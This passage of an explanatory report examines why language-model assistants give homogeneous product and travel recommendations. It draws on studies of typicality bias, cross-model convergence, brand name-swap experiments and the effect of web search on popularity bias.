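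because $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log p(y)}$ is just $p(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$. When several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels out. What remains is the temperature formula with $\gamma$ in place of $1/T$. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, then $\gamma$ is 2, and the four drill makers get 53, 30, 13 and 3% at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 as well would give an exponent of 4 and the leader about 72%.

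This could help explain Craftsman's absence from the drill lists. Suppose 30% of the drill advice in the training text recommends a leading brand and 2% recommends a smaller one. The raw model would name the leader 15 times as often as the smaller brand, and a tuned model with $\gamma = 2$ would name it 225 times as often.

To check whether $\alpha$ is positive, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public collection of human ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters still tended to find the more predictable answer more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the raw model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

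These estimates don't give the size of $\gamma$ in any real assistant. That depends on $\beta$, which varies between training runs, and the fit used log-probability per word fragment, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Two equally correct answers can also differ in clarity, so part of the 0.57 may reflect real quality. The raters judged whole passages of text. They could plausibly reward a predictable brand name in the same way, but this is untested. If the bias is real, more ratings won't remove it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfect estimate of what raters prefer would preserve their taste for conventional answers.

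Typicality bias also doesn't fully explain the repetition. Zhang and colleagues measured how varied a model's poems were at each stage of training, using Tulu 3, whose developers published the intermediate versions. Their score is one minus the average similarity of the poems' *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. It was 45% for the raw model, 21% after supervised fine-tuning and 11% after preference tuning. So more than half of the variety was lost before training used any rater's preferences. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to narrow a model, though. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, it can leave answers either less or more varied than the examples it trains on, depending on the model and the data.

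### Asking for a distribution

Zhang and colleagues propose a prompting method called *verbalized sampling*, which asks the model to draw, say, five answers at random from all those it could give and to state a probability for each. A tuned model tends to give the most typical response to a request. If someone asks for one joke, that response is the most typical joke, but if they ask for a distribution of jokes, it is a varied set, which should be closer to what the model learned before tuning.

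In creative writing, the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct requests did. In poems from the preference-tuned version of Tulu 3, it kept about 67% of the raw model's variety, compared with 24% for direct requests. When Zhang and colleagues asked for US states, direct requests kept producing California and Texas. Under the new prompt, Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities close to each state name's frequency in a large public collection of training text.

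That last result would only partly help someone shopping for a drill. A prompt that undoes the sharpening would move the four makers' shares from 53, 30, 13 and 3% back to 40, 30, 20 and 10%, so the same maker would still lead. Any popularity bias in the training text would also remain.

Much of the benefit of verbalized sampling seems to come from asking for several answers at once. People rated pairs of jokes from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). The average was 1.83 when the model wrote the jokes one at a time, 2.93 when it wrote a plain list of five, and 3.01 with verbalized sampling. For poems, the plain list helped much less (the averages were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39). *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all the answers worked as well as verbalized sampling, or better, on questions with many valid answers. After 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request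 had covered 93% of the valid ones and the original verbalized-sampling prompt 78%. Requests for products usually produce a list anyway, so verbalized sampling may add little there.

### Do different models give the same answers?

Sharpening makes a model repeat itself, but it makes two models more alike only if they already share a favourite. If one assistant slightly prefers DeWalt to Makita and another slightly prefers Makita, they will often agree by chance at a temperature of 1. Near zero, each always names its own favourite, so they never agree. In Manic's shopping test, three Claude models never picked the same top product, so even models from one company can have different favourites.

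The best-known evidence that models converge comes from *Artificial Hivemind* by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests based on what people had typed into a chatbot, such as requests for a motto or a product description. They collected 50 answers to each request from every model, and described 25 of the models in detail. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2. Some answers shared exact wording. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" to advertise phone cases.

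Unrelated requests are an easy comparison, however, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison, between answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as metaphors of time as a river and as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20 to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, compared with at least 61% of all same-request pairs in Jiang and colleagues' data. So some convergence remains, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same question.

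Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about 12 topics. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters of metaphors for time, rivers and weavers. The newer models mentioned a river in 80.5% of 750 answers about time and a weaver in 14%, and they also gave many rarer ideas. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics, so this famous example overstates how alike the answers usually are. Asking for originality reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but did not clearly increase the number of different ideas.

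Neither study could compare the models with people, who also often call time a river. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect metaphors from paid volunteers, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Embeddings are an even poorer guide to product recommendations. Two lists of drills with no brand in common would probably still score as similar, since both are lists of drills. It is better to count matching names, as *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) did. It asked 105 models, eight times each, to name one example of each of 96 categories in a single word. The models answered Toyota for a car brand 94% of the time, and oak for a tree and hammer for a tool 95% of the time each. In 28 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of responses. When told simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. The big companies' models gave answers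 at least as concentrated as the whole group's, so small models do not explain the repetition.

Unlike the metaphor studies, the census also compares models with people. Parikh had records of the examples people give for 20 of the categories, and the models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of them. When models didn't give the most common answer, they mostly chose the same alternative. For example, mustard made up 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup. One-word answers may exaggerate the concentration that matters to a shopper, because a list of five could include both ketchup and mustard. But removing the one-word limit barely changed the leading answers in most categories, except those whose answers are people's names.

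Word frequency doesn't explain which answers are most popular. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", yet carrot took 92% of the vegetable answers and potato only 4 of 828. The top answer was the most common word in just 14 of the 96 categories. Exaggerating the differences in word frequency would therefore make one answer dominate, but usually not the one that models actually give. The cause must be more specific, perhaps how often a word appears as an example of its category. In the same way, DeWalt's mentions in advice about drills would matter more than its total mentions.

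### Are newer models more alike?

The 2026 studies have conflicting results. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 open models from five families, with one release per family per year from 2024 to 2026. Answers from different models became 10% closer when measured by embeddings, but 9.6% further apart when matched sentence by sentence. Sentence matching is probably the better measure of content here, because it correlated more strongly with people's judgments of shared meaning (0.61, against 0.42 for embeddings).

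Qiu and colleagues used 25 measures, covering wording, layout and tone as well as content. Between 2024 and 2026, models became more repetitive on 17 of the 22 measures that changed clearly, and less like one another on 14 of 21. Sharpening would have this effect on models with somewhat different favourites. Many of the differences would matter little to a shopper, though. For example, one of the largest increases was in how models end their answers.

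In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) compared the judgments of 18 models from 11 companies with those of human readers and found that newer models agreed with each other more. Two models from 2024 had an agreement score of 0.056 and two from 2026 scored 0.178, while two readers scored 0.040. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, which come from rival companies, scored 0.203, about twice GPT-4o's score with itself on a repeated request.

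In Parikh's census, later GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models moved towards the common answers, but the fifth generation of Claude moved away from them. The studies may disagree partly because Qiu and colleagues' open models were mostly small. In Nakayashiki and Watanabe's data, the smallest models agreed with each other no more than readers did. The studies also measured different things. If two models both choose Toyota but give different reasons, the census would count them as identical, but a sentence-by-sentence comparison would not.

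### Right answers, wrong answers and good answers

Models also agree because they are often right. If two models each get 90% of exam questions right, independently of each other, they will both give the right answer to 81% of them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore counted only how often two models chose the same wrong answer.

The study compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had guessed at random. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, where 71 models had answered 14,042 questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. In a third test, 20 models rated how well CVs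 fitted job descriptions, and their ratings tended to differ from a human rater's in the same direction.

More accurate models made more similar errors. On the HELM leaderboard, Kim and colleagues' regression predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will give the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong. For two models whose accuracy is one standard deviation above average, the prediction is about 74%. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy added about 5 percentage points. Models from the same company also agreed more on both leaderboards, but accuracy still predicted agreement after the researchers controlled for company.

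Part of the accuracy effect may come from the test itself. Some wrong answers are nearly right, as Kim and colleagues point out, and a good model is more likely to choose those than absurd ones. If the official answer to a question is itself mistaken, accurate models will agree on the true answer, and their agreement will count as a shared error in the study.

None of this carries over directly to choosing a drill, because that question usually has many good answers. Suppose a thousand people ask which battery fits a particular drill. If every assistant gives the right answer, more variety could only mean more mistakes. Now suppose they ask which drill to buy, and four are equally good. If every assistant names the same one, the advice is good but no better than if they had named different ones. The other three makers get no customers this way, and a hidden fault in the chosen drill affects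 all thousand buyers instead of about 250. If the option can't be shared, such as a flat for a given week, most of the thousand can't have it.

Sharpening makes a model's most likely answers even more likely. If a model gives the right answer to a maths question 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, halving the temperature raises its accuracy to 69%. Sharpening can lower accuracy if the model gives wrong answers a higher probability than right ones, and *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) measures the gap between the two. When the options are four equally good drills, there is no accuracy to gain, so sharpening can only narrow the choice.

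### Where the similarity comes from

Good models can agree in exams because they find the correct answers, but that can't explain why they answer "carrot" when asked for a vegetable, since "potato" is just as correct. Two assistants that chose independently and evenly among four equally good drills would agree a quarter of the time. If they agree more often, they must have something else in common.

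Different models may give similar answers because rival companies train them on overlapping collections of web pages, which should lead them to pick up similar associations even before fine-tuning. Parikh cites Fortier and colleagues, who argue that supervised fine-tuning reveals and amplifies a convergence already present before it. But models trained on human writing should give answers about as varied as people's, and the models in Parikh's study were usually less varied. Shared text could give models the same favourite answer, and fine-tuning could then exaggerate their preference for it.

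The evidence on tuning comes from the few developers who publish their models at each stage of training. Parikh examined three such series and found that supervised fine-tuning moved the models furthest towards the common answers and that little changed afterwards. Qiu and colleagues compared OLMo 3 with Tulu 3 and found that the embedding distance between them fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after preference tuning. They did not treat the raw models as directly comparable, so their results can't show whether supervised fine-tuning or preference tuning matters more. Both studies implicate tuning, but not necessarily shared tuning data. Shared data is likely for OLMo 3 and Tulu 3, which both come from the Allen Institute for AI, but companies that used entirely separate data could still push their models the same way if their raters had similar tastes.

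Two models may also give similar answers because one learned from the other's output. Jiang and colleagues raise this possibility but could not test it, since most companies don't disclose what they train on. Shared mistakes are better evidence of a link than shared good answers, because models are less likely to make the same mistakes independently. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. They knew of no public link between the two. Overlapping web text is very unlikely to explain such a close match, so one model may derive from the other, or both from a common source. For most pairs the evidence is much weaker. Parikh found that models from the same family share unusual answers more often than expected, but eight answers per category were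 too few to link any one model to another.

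## A known name against an unknown one

Different models often propose the same brands, but their lists don't show whether the brand name or the product itself leads to the choice. A DeWalt drill may differ from a Craftsman drill in price and power as well as in name. Lists generated from memory also leave out brands that were absent from the model's training data, so they can't show how it would treat an unfamiliar brand.

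A name-swap experiment tests for familiarity bias by showing a model the same description under different names. It avoids both problems because the model doesn't have to recall anything. If a model picks a drill 70% of the time under a famous name and 40% under an invented one, the 30-point difference measures the bias. Monaco and colleagues compare the method with hiring studies in which researchers sent out CVs that differed only in the applicant's name. Models also tend to favour certain positions in a list, so a careful researcher varies the order and checks that the models don't know the invented names.

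### Ten creams that differ only in name

Chu and Hou (2026) ran this test on skincare in *Incumbent Advantage*. Each request came from an imaginary 25-year-old programmer with oily skin and listed ten products, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones. All ten had the same ingredients, price, rating (4.5 stars) and number of reviews (5,000). The real brands were CeraVe for moisturisers and cleansers, Paula's Choice for exfoliants and EltaMD for sunscreens. A language model made up the other names, such as PureGlow Essence, and the researchers discarded any that had more than 100 Google results or that the tested models associated with a product.

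Chu and Hou asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash for a single recommendation, in English and Chinese, and the models chose the real brand in all 670 valid trials. Random selection would have produced it about 67 times. The trials mostly repeat the same few requests and involve only three real brands, so they are much weaker evidence about brands in general than trials of 670 separate products would be.

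EltaMD won every time even in Chinese, although the same models included it in at most 20% of the top-five sunscreen lists they gave from memory in that language. So a brand that a model rarely recalls can still beat every unknown brand once somebody includes it among the options.

Chu and Hou then compared one real brand with one invented brand and gave the invented one a small advantage. They repeated this with USB-C cables (Anker was the real brand) and AA batteries (Duracell), which buyers can judge more easily from their specifications. The smallest advantages they tested appear, from the published thresholds, to be a rating 0.1 stars higher, a price 10% lower and twice as many reviews. The table gives the share of comparisons that the invented brand won.

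| Advantage of the invented brand | Skincare | Cables | Batteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4–6% | 1–2% | 0–1% |
| 0.1 stars | 64% | 43% | 67% |
| 10% lower price | 67% | 47% | 84% |
| Twice as many reviews | 80% | 76% | 78% |

Chu and Hou estimate from the skincare results that the invented brand would win half the time with an extra 0.075 stars, a 7.3% lower price or 1.6 times as many reviews. They did not test a 0.075-star advantage. The figure relies on the win rate rising in a straight line between no advantage and 0.1 stars, but the rate might jump as soon as the ratings differ at all.

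The estimate also averages over models that behave very differently. With an extra 0.1 stars, the invented skincare brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 83% with Gemini, but only 22% with Claude. Claude's figure levelled off at 42.5% as the rating advantage grew. But when the invented product was better than the real one on the specifications as a whole, the real brand won only 3% of the time across the three models.

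*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports that a higher rating made 14 of 17 models 30 to 80 percentage points more likely to choose a product, even though customer ratings often correlate poorly with more objective measures of quality. An advantage of 0.1 stars was enough to outweigh a famous name, but this may be due as much to the strong influence of ratings as to the weak influence of brands.

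In a further test, the models ranked ten products whose rating, price and reviews ranged from poor to excellent. These details explained 82.4% of the variance in rank, position in the list 6.5% and brand 1.2%. Brand explained so little here, despite deciding all 670 earlier picks, because it mattered much only when the details were middling. In that case, real brands had an average rank of 1.5 and invented ones 5.6. Both averaged first place when their details were excellent and came near the bottom when their details were poor. Brand would have explained more of the variance if the products had been closer in quality, so 1.2% is not a general measure of how much brands matter.

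Real brands might win because models penalize unknown names rather than favor known ones. Chu and Hou reply that a small advantage would not overcome a strong penalty, and that a penalty should apply equally against any real brand, whereas Anker was harder to beat than Duracell. These are good arguments against a strong penalty, but a mild one would fit the results. Chu and Hou attribute Anker's stronger result to a greater presence in the training data, but they did not measure this, and Duracell is also well known.

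### Full pages from real companies

A test with one real brand among invented ones can't show whether a brand benefits from being famous or only from being known. That requires comparing real brands that differ in popularity, which Monaco and colleagues did in a second study alongside their audit of search assistants. For each of 24 Italian shopping questions about insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty, they collected the full text of five product pages from real brands' websites. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Perplexity's Sonar and DeepSeek-V3.2 then ranked the five pages with web search off.

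Four of the five pages stayed the same throughout. The fifth, the target, had ranked near the middle in a trial run, so its rank could rise or fall. The researchers replaced every name on it, including the web address, and left the rest of the text unchanged. They also rotated the order so that every page appeared equally often in each position. The main experiment produced 38,400 rankings.

The target's average rank was 3.21 under its own brand and product name and 3.65 under invented ones, a loss of 0.44 places (95% interval 0.23 to 0.69). The loss ranged from 0.24 places with DeepSeek to 0.57 with GPT-5.5, and from about 0.25 in sport and travel to 0.68 in fashion and beauty. It also varied by question. With the original wording, the pages of Montblanc, Allianz Direct and the tour operator Veratour each lost more than 1.3 places.

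Brand recognition explains only part of the 0.44. Inventing only the product name lowered the page by 0.14 places, and the text may also suit the company that wrote it better than any other. A cleaner test compares two brands unrelated to the page. The page ranked 0.19 places higher under a less popular real brand than under an invented one, with the same invented product name in both cases. The difference was 0.29 in the 15 questions where the researchers could also use a real product of the less popular brand. Recognition alone therefore seems to raise the page by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 places.

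By contrast, a more popular real brand gained only 0.05 places over a less popular one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95% interval runs from −0.11 to 0.22, so the effect could still be as large as the 0.19 for recognition.

The test may also have missed an effect because it measured popularity by Google searches for the brand's name alone. For a question about cheap car hire, this made Renault the better-known brand and Avis the target, although most people who search for Renault are probably not looking to hire a car. Zara was the better-known brand in two questions about perfume. In the 14 questions where the models also rated the better-known brand as better known than the target, its gain over the less popular brand was 0.15 places, which was still not significant. A fairer test would use a measure that combined the brand with the product, as Malthouse and colleagues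 did for drills.

In tests by Monaco and colleagues, rewording product pages did little to help unknown brands. Such rewording is a form of *generative engine optimization* (GEO), which means writing product pages so that language models are more likely to recommend the product. GPT-5.5 rewrote each target page in three ways: with headings and the decisive information first, in smoother prose, and in a more authoritative tone. DeepSeek checked that no rewrite added or removed a fact. On average the rewrites moved a page up by 0.02 places, and the 95% interval rules out a gain above 0.05. They helped invented brands no more than real ones. Adding new claims, such as the fictitious clinical trials that Chu and Hou also tried, can have a much larger effect.

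### Why the two results differ so much

A simple model of choice can produce both total dominance and a loss of less than half a place. Suppose a model gives each option a score for its description and adds a small bonus $b$ if it recognises the name. If ten descriptions are identical, any bonus puts the only known brand first every time. If the descriptions differ, the bonus changes the order of two options only when their scores are less than $b$ apart. Let $g$ be the average gap between neighbouring options. An option in the middle of the ranking that loses its bonus then falls by about

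$$\text{places lost} \approx \frac{b}{g}$$

A loss of 0.44 places would mean that the name is worth a bit less than half the usual gap between neighbouring pages. (This ignores randomness in the model's answers, and the fit between page and brand that also contributed to the 0.44.)

Full descriptions should therefore weaken the effect of a name, because they give the model more reasons to prefer one product to another. Chu and Hou's products had identical specifications and a brief, neutral description, while the Italian pages described different products at length. A study of websites supports this explanation. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search for products, hotels and research papers. The models preferred results from certain sites, but less strongly when the researchers supplied information that was missing from the results. Neither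 brand study varied the amount of detail, so the same test would be worth running on brands.

Asking for a single pick also makes a small preference look large. A brand that comes first in every trial scores 100%, whether it wins narrowly or easily. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Chu and Hou found a large effect in rankings too. With middling details, the difference of about four places was nearly half the distance from first to tenth, while the difference of 0.44 places on the Italian pages was about a tenth of the distance from first to fifth.

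The competing brands also differed. The real skincare brand was the only known name among ten, so only it could benefit from recognition. The Italian target competed with four real brands, so it had no such advantage under its own name, and it became the only unknown brand on the list when it was given an invented one.

### Recognition and reputation

Both experiments suggest that recognition decides the choice when the descriptions are the same but matters much less when they differ. Claude is a partial exception, since it often chose the known brand even when the invented one had a better rating.

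Real names can have larger effects because models associate them with more than just being familiar. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) gave two small models, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, questions about home internet and business software. Each question came with five products, described in profiles of equal length and in an excerpt from another website. They either hid or revealed the brand names and counted how often each product reached the top three.

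Revealing the names changed these counts more than repeating the request did, by a factor of 2.1 with the GPT model and 3.3 with Gemini. With the GPT model, Google Fiber gained 12 percentage points and Loopio, a small software company, gained 16. But Spectrum, one of the large providers, lost 33 points when its name was revealed. Chen and Koudas explain that it is a cable company and that models rank it lower for questions about fibre internet.

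Telling the models to disregard the names did not remove the effect. In another version, Chen and Koudas told the models that they had assigned the names at random. The same profile still reached the GPT model's top three 80% of the time under one name and 39% under another. This 41-point range compares the most and least favoured real names, so it measures reputation rather than recognition. The range was only 18 points with Gemini.

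A preferred name can outweigh a better match, so the preference does more than break ties. Song and colleagues compared pairs of search results in which one result met one fewer of the user's requirements. When the worse result came from a site the model generally preferred and the better one from a site it avoided, models that chose only one of the two chose the worse result 68% of the time. When both sites were neutral, they did so 19% of the time. These were real search results that may have differed in other ways, so the site names may not explain the whole gap. But in a separate test that kept titles and content the same, changing the site's label changed how often models chose a result.

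Size seems to matter less than reputation. For the 26 categories where models name a market leader such as Nike but pick another brand such as Brooks, Parikh also offered three open models a list of both brands and a third. After preference tuning, the models gave the smaller or more specialised brand about 69 to 76% of the probability they divided between it and the usual leader. Parikh selected these categories because the pick differed from the leader, so they are not typical, but they show that being the biggest of several known brands is often not enough to be the models' choice.

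A company, then, probably gains the most by going from unknown to known. This is consistent with the popularity bias in lists that models write from memory, because a model can recall a popular brand more easily without favoring it when comparing it with other known brands.

### Is it reasonable to prefer the known brand?

If two creams look equally good, a track record is a relevant reason to choose one. Ratings often come from people who have just started using a product, so they are little help in judging whether it causes problems after a year or whether the company honours its guarantees. A brand with decades of customers has had more opportunities to be caught selling something bad. If this makes CeraVe even slightly the safer choice, someone who wants one cream should choose it every time. CeraVe's 670 wins out of 670 therefore show that the models consistently rate it above the invented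 names, but not that they overrate it.

The invented creams were also a little suspicious. A product with 5,000 reviews would normally have left some trace on the web, so a name completely unfamiliar to the model is some reason to doubt the reviews.

Models' choices also depend on what a name is known for. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models identical content and changed only the source. The models chose Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics but 51% of the time for groceries. They chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medical papers and 19% of the time for computer vision papers. A general preference for famous names would not explain these differences between subjects.

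Still, models don't weigh evidence as a careful buyer would. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about one star, an average over 5,000 reviews has a margin of error of about 0.03 stars, and one over 10,000 reviews about 0.02. Doubling the number of reviews therefore shows little except that more people bought the cream. Yet that doubling was enough for the invented skincare brand to win 80% of the time. Khan and colleagues found similar oddities with the credentials of news outlets. Models often weighted an outlet's age differently depending on whether the text gave its years in business or its founding date, and some preferred outlets with fewer followers.

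The argument from track records is also weakest for new companies. A model can't recognise a company founded after its training data ends, however good the company's record has since become. The name is then unfamiliar because of the model's age, which is no evidence about the product. A known name is also useful evidence only if it is genuine. Monaco and colleagues point out that a seller could exploit the preference by putting a known brand on its own page, and a model that reads only the page may be unable to detect this.

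## What web search changes: brands, destinations and news sources

So far, web search seems to do little to help lesser-known companies. Popular brands keep about the same lead when assistants search, partly because the model decides what to search for and partly because the pages it finds seem to favour well-known names too. In principle, search should help more, because it lets the model find and read the websites of companies too new or obscure for it to recognise, and should make it depend less on which names were common in its training text.

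### How a search narrows the options

Chen and Koudas studied how ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity search the web, from writing queries and retrieving pages to selecting among them and composing an answer. Every day from June to September 2026, they sent the three engines 651 questions about home internet in the United States. They then sent the questions again in a way that revealed each engine's queries and the pages it found.

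The AI search engines generated new queries for every answer, and the pages they found were rarely the ones that Google or Bing returned. Every page that ChatGPT cited came from its own search. A website that ranks well on Google can therefore be missing from ChatGPT's results.

Chen and Koudas then compared pages of the same website. Properties such as a page's length, its headings and how well it matched the questions explained only 2.8% of the variation in how often ChatGPT cited it, while retrieval explained 32%. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because ChatGPT can't cite a page it hasn't retrieved, but 2.8% is still low. Pages with a block of frequently asked questions, a common piece of GEO advice, had 18% more citations in comparisons across websites, but no more than other pages of the same website. The websites that use these blocks apparently get more citations for other reasons.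 Pages worded more like the questions people ask did have more citations, even within a website.

A page's success was also short-lived. The researchers split the three months into two-week periods and compared how success varied among each website's pages. For ChatGPT, neighbouring periods shared 40% of this variation, while periods ten weeks apart shared only 14%.

Assistants that search the web can also rely on very different parts of it. ChatGPT cited two pages per answer on average, and 64% of its citations went to internet providers' own websites. Gemini cited ten pages per answer, and 83% of its citations went to other websites, including 13% to Reddit. Perplexity cited nothing in 96% of its answers.

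### Popular brands with search on and off

Asking an assistant the same questions with search on and off can show whether search weakens popularity bias. Monaco and colleagues did this in October 2026 with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar. They took phrases that Italians type into Google, left out any that named a brand, and turned 80 of them into questions, such as which motorbike insurance to choose. The questions covered insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty, with 20 for each sector. Each engine answered every question ten times under each set of conditions, which produced 19,200 answers.

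The researchers measured popularity by $v_b$, the number of monthly Google searches in Italy for the name of brand $b$. They then fitted a straight line to the share of answers that mentioned each brand:

$$\text{mention rate of } b = a + \beta \log_{10}(1 + v_b)$$

The slope $\beta$ is how many more answers in every 100 mention a brand when people search for it ten times as often. It was 0.87 with web search off and 0.89 with it on. The 95% interval for the difference is −0.03 to 0.07, so on average web search left the bias almost unchanged.

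A slope below 1 is larger than it may look, because mention rates are low. They cover all the questions in a sector, and a maker of tennis rackets won't appear in answers about treadmills. Even the most popular fifth of brands appeared in only 1.2 to 5.3% of answers, depending on the engine, while the least popular fifth appeared in under 1%. Among brands whose official website the researchers knew, engines with search on mentioned and cited the most popular fifth 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand.

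Some of this advantage may come from selling more kinds of products. Adidas makes both trekking shoes and padel rackets, so it can appear in answers to more of the sport questions than a company that makes only rackets. The size of the slope also depends on which brands are in the data. It rises to about 1.6 if each engine's data include only brands that the engine mentioned at least ten times. Neither problem much affects the comparison between search on and search off, since the questions were the same and the two slopes stayed close for every set of brands. *Invisible to the Machine* (2026), an audit of restaurants, cafés and bars, uses a complete census of the market, so it doesn't choose names by how often assistants mention them.

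The average combines changes in opposite directions. In insurance, search made the slope steeper for GPT (from 0.71 to 1.52) and for Perplexity (from 0.06 to 0.97). It made the slope flatter for GPT in travel (from 0.70 to 0.54) and for Perplexity in sport (from 0.79 to 0.45). The other eight combinations of engine and sector showed no clear change.

Gemini's results are weaker evidence about the effect of search, because it searched in only 44% of the calls where search was available. Its slope was 0.95 when it searched, compared with 1.34 when search was off. This might mean that search reduces the bias, but because search was optional, Gemini may have searched more often for questions where famous brands matter less. GPT searched in 98% of calls and Perplexity in all of them, and neither model's overall slope was clearly different with search on than with it off.

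### Names from memory and names from the web

Popular brands could keep their lead because the model draws on parametric memory when it starts searching. GPT writes its first query before seeing any results, and the questions named no brands, so any brand in that query must come from parametric memory. In travel, Monaco and colleagues found that 45% of the mentioned brands in the most popular fifth were already in the first query, compared with 7% in the least popular fifth. In insurance, the figures were 8% and 1%. The other two sectors showed no clear difference.

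A brand in the first query has a large advantage. If a model asked for a cheap cruise searches for "Carnival cruise offers", it will find pages about Carnival, which its answer can cite. The answer will look as if it came from the web even though the model supplied the name before searching. The travel results partly support Rand Fishkin's claim that assistants mostly work this way, but even in travel, most of the popular brands GPT mentioned were not in its first query.

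It is hard to tell afterwards where an assistant got a name. The brand's name appeared on at least one returned page for 95.5% of GPT's mentions, 97.3% of Perplexity's and 60.9% of Gemini's, although the researchers couldn't check another quarter of Gemini's. Chen and Koudas, by contrast, found no supporting page for 46% of the brands that ChatGPT named. They studied a smaller GPT model and a market with a few large, familiar providers, which may explain part of the gap. The measures also differ, since a page can more easily contain a brand's name than support a recommendation.

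There is also good evidence that search results affect which brands appear. Monaco and colleagues compared pairs of answers to the same question and found that answers with more similar queries also had more similar brands. They had expected different searches to change an answer's sources but not its brands, because the brands would come from the model's memory. For GPT, however, the relationship was almost as strong for brands (a slope of 3.57) as for sources (4.10). Two queries might look alike just because both contain the same brand, but when the researchers removed brand names, the slope for brands fell only to 3.05.

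Perplexity's answers about insurance suggest that the web has its own popularity bias. With search off, Perplexity almost never named an insurer. With search on, it named popular insurers more often than others. The names probably came from the pages it found, though it may have picked the more familiar ones from them.

A model's training data and its web search results can both favour the same brands, so correcting only one may not be enough. A query without brand names will still return articles that discuss the market leaders, and varied articles are less useful if the model searched only for companies from its training data.

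Search adds more when a model has little about a subject in memory. Chen and Koudas also sent 55 questions about a market of small business-software companies, about which the models had very little in memory. A company in this market held a stable position in the answers only if the search found evidence about it. Being easy to find may therefore matter more for these companies than for a large internet provider, which the model can name without searching.

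### What changes when the buyer says more

Monaco and colleagues also put a short description of the buyer before the question. One traveller, for instance, was single, had average travel experience and wanted to spend as little as possible. They changed the buyer's attitude to price in a second description and the buyer's circumstances or experience in a third.

Without a description of the buyer, the slope on popularity was 0.98. The first description lowered it the most, to 0.80, removing about a fifth of the bias. The second lowered it to 0.85. With the third it was 0.89, which was not clearly different from the slope with no description.

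The buyer descriptions also changed what the engines searched for. In every sector except insurance, describing the buyer as having little money raised the share of calls with a price word in the queries from 25–46% to 86–96%. A cheap hotel chain that rarely appears in general travel articles is more likely to appear on pages about low prices. Similarly, describing the buyer as a home hobbyist brought Craftsman into the drill lists.

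More detail about the buyer doesn't reliably lead to lesser-known brands, though. For insurance, describing the buyer as happy to pay more for quality made GPT's slope steeper (from 0.91 to 1.59) and Gemini's flatter (from 3.56 to 2.22). Gemini also searched less often when it had a description, in 37 to 42% of calls instead of 61%, so its results combine the effects of the description and of searching less.

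### Asking for a quiet city

None of those buyers asked for a lesser-known option, but *SynthTRIPs* (Banerjee, Satish and colleagues, 2025), a test of travel advice, included requests for one. The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro write thousands of requests for European city trips and then answer them using web search. The model had to choose from 200 cities, which the researchers had divided into three levels of popularity by number of Tripadvisor reviews.

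On average, 79% of the recommended cities were in the most popular group. The share was still 77% when the request was for a little-known city. One request was for a less-visited city with historical sites and museums for a trip in July, and the recommendations included Prague and Budapest, where July is peak season.

The 79% is less extreme than it looks, because picking at random from the 200 cities would have given about 59% from the most popular group. The 77% is more worrying, since the person's request seems to have had almost no effect on the model's suggestions. But some requests may not have asked clearly for little-known cities. The researchers gave the model a set of conditions for each request, and in one of the three versions the finished text left out most of them. If they sorted requests by the intended conditions instead of the final wording, some of the "little-known" requests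 would have looked like ordinary ones.

A less popular city is not necessarily a good answer either. For the July trip, the suggestions from the researchers' database included Ioannina in Greece, but also Syktyvkar in northern Russia, which few people would consider practical for a summer break.

Banerjee and colleagues called the test preliminary. It shows that web access did not make Gemini 1.5 Pro follow a simple request, but that model is now several generations old, and current models may well do better. Running the same requests through them would be easy.

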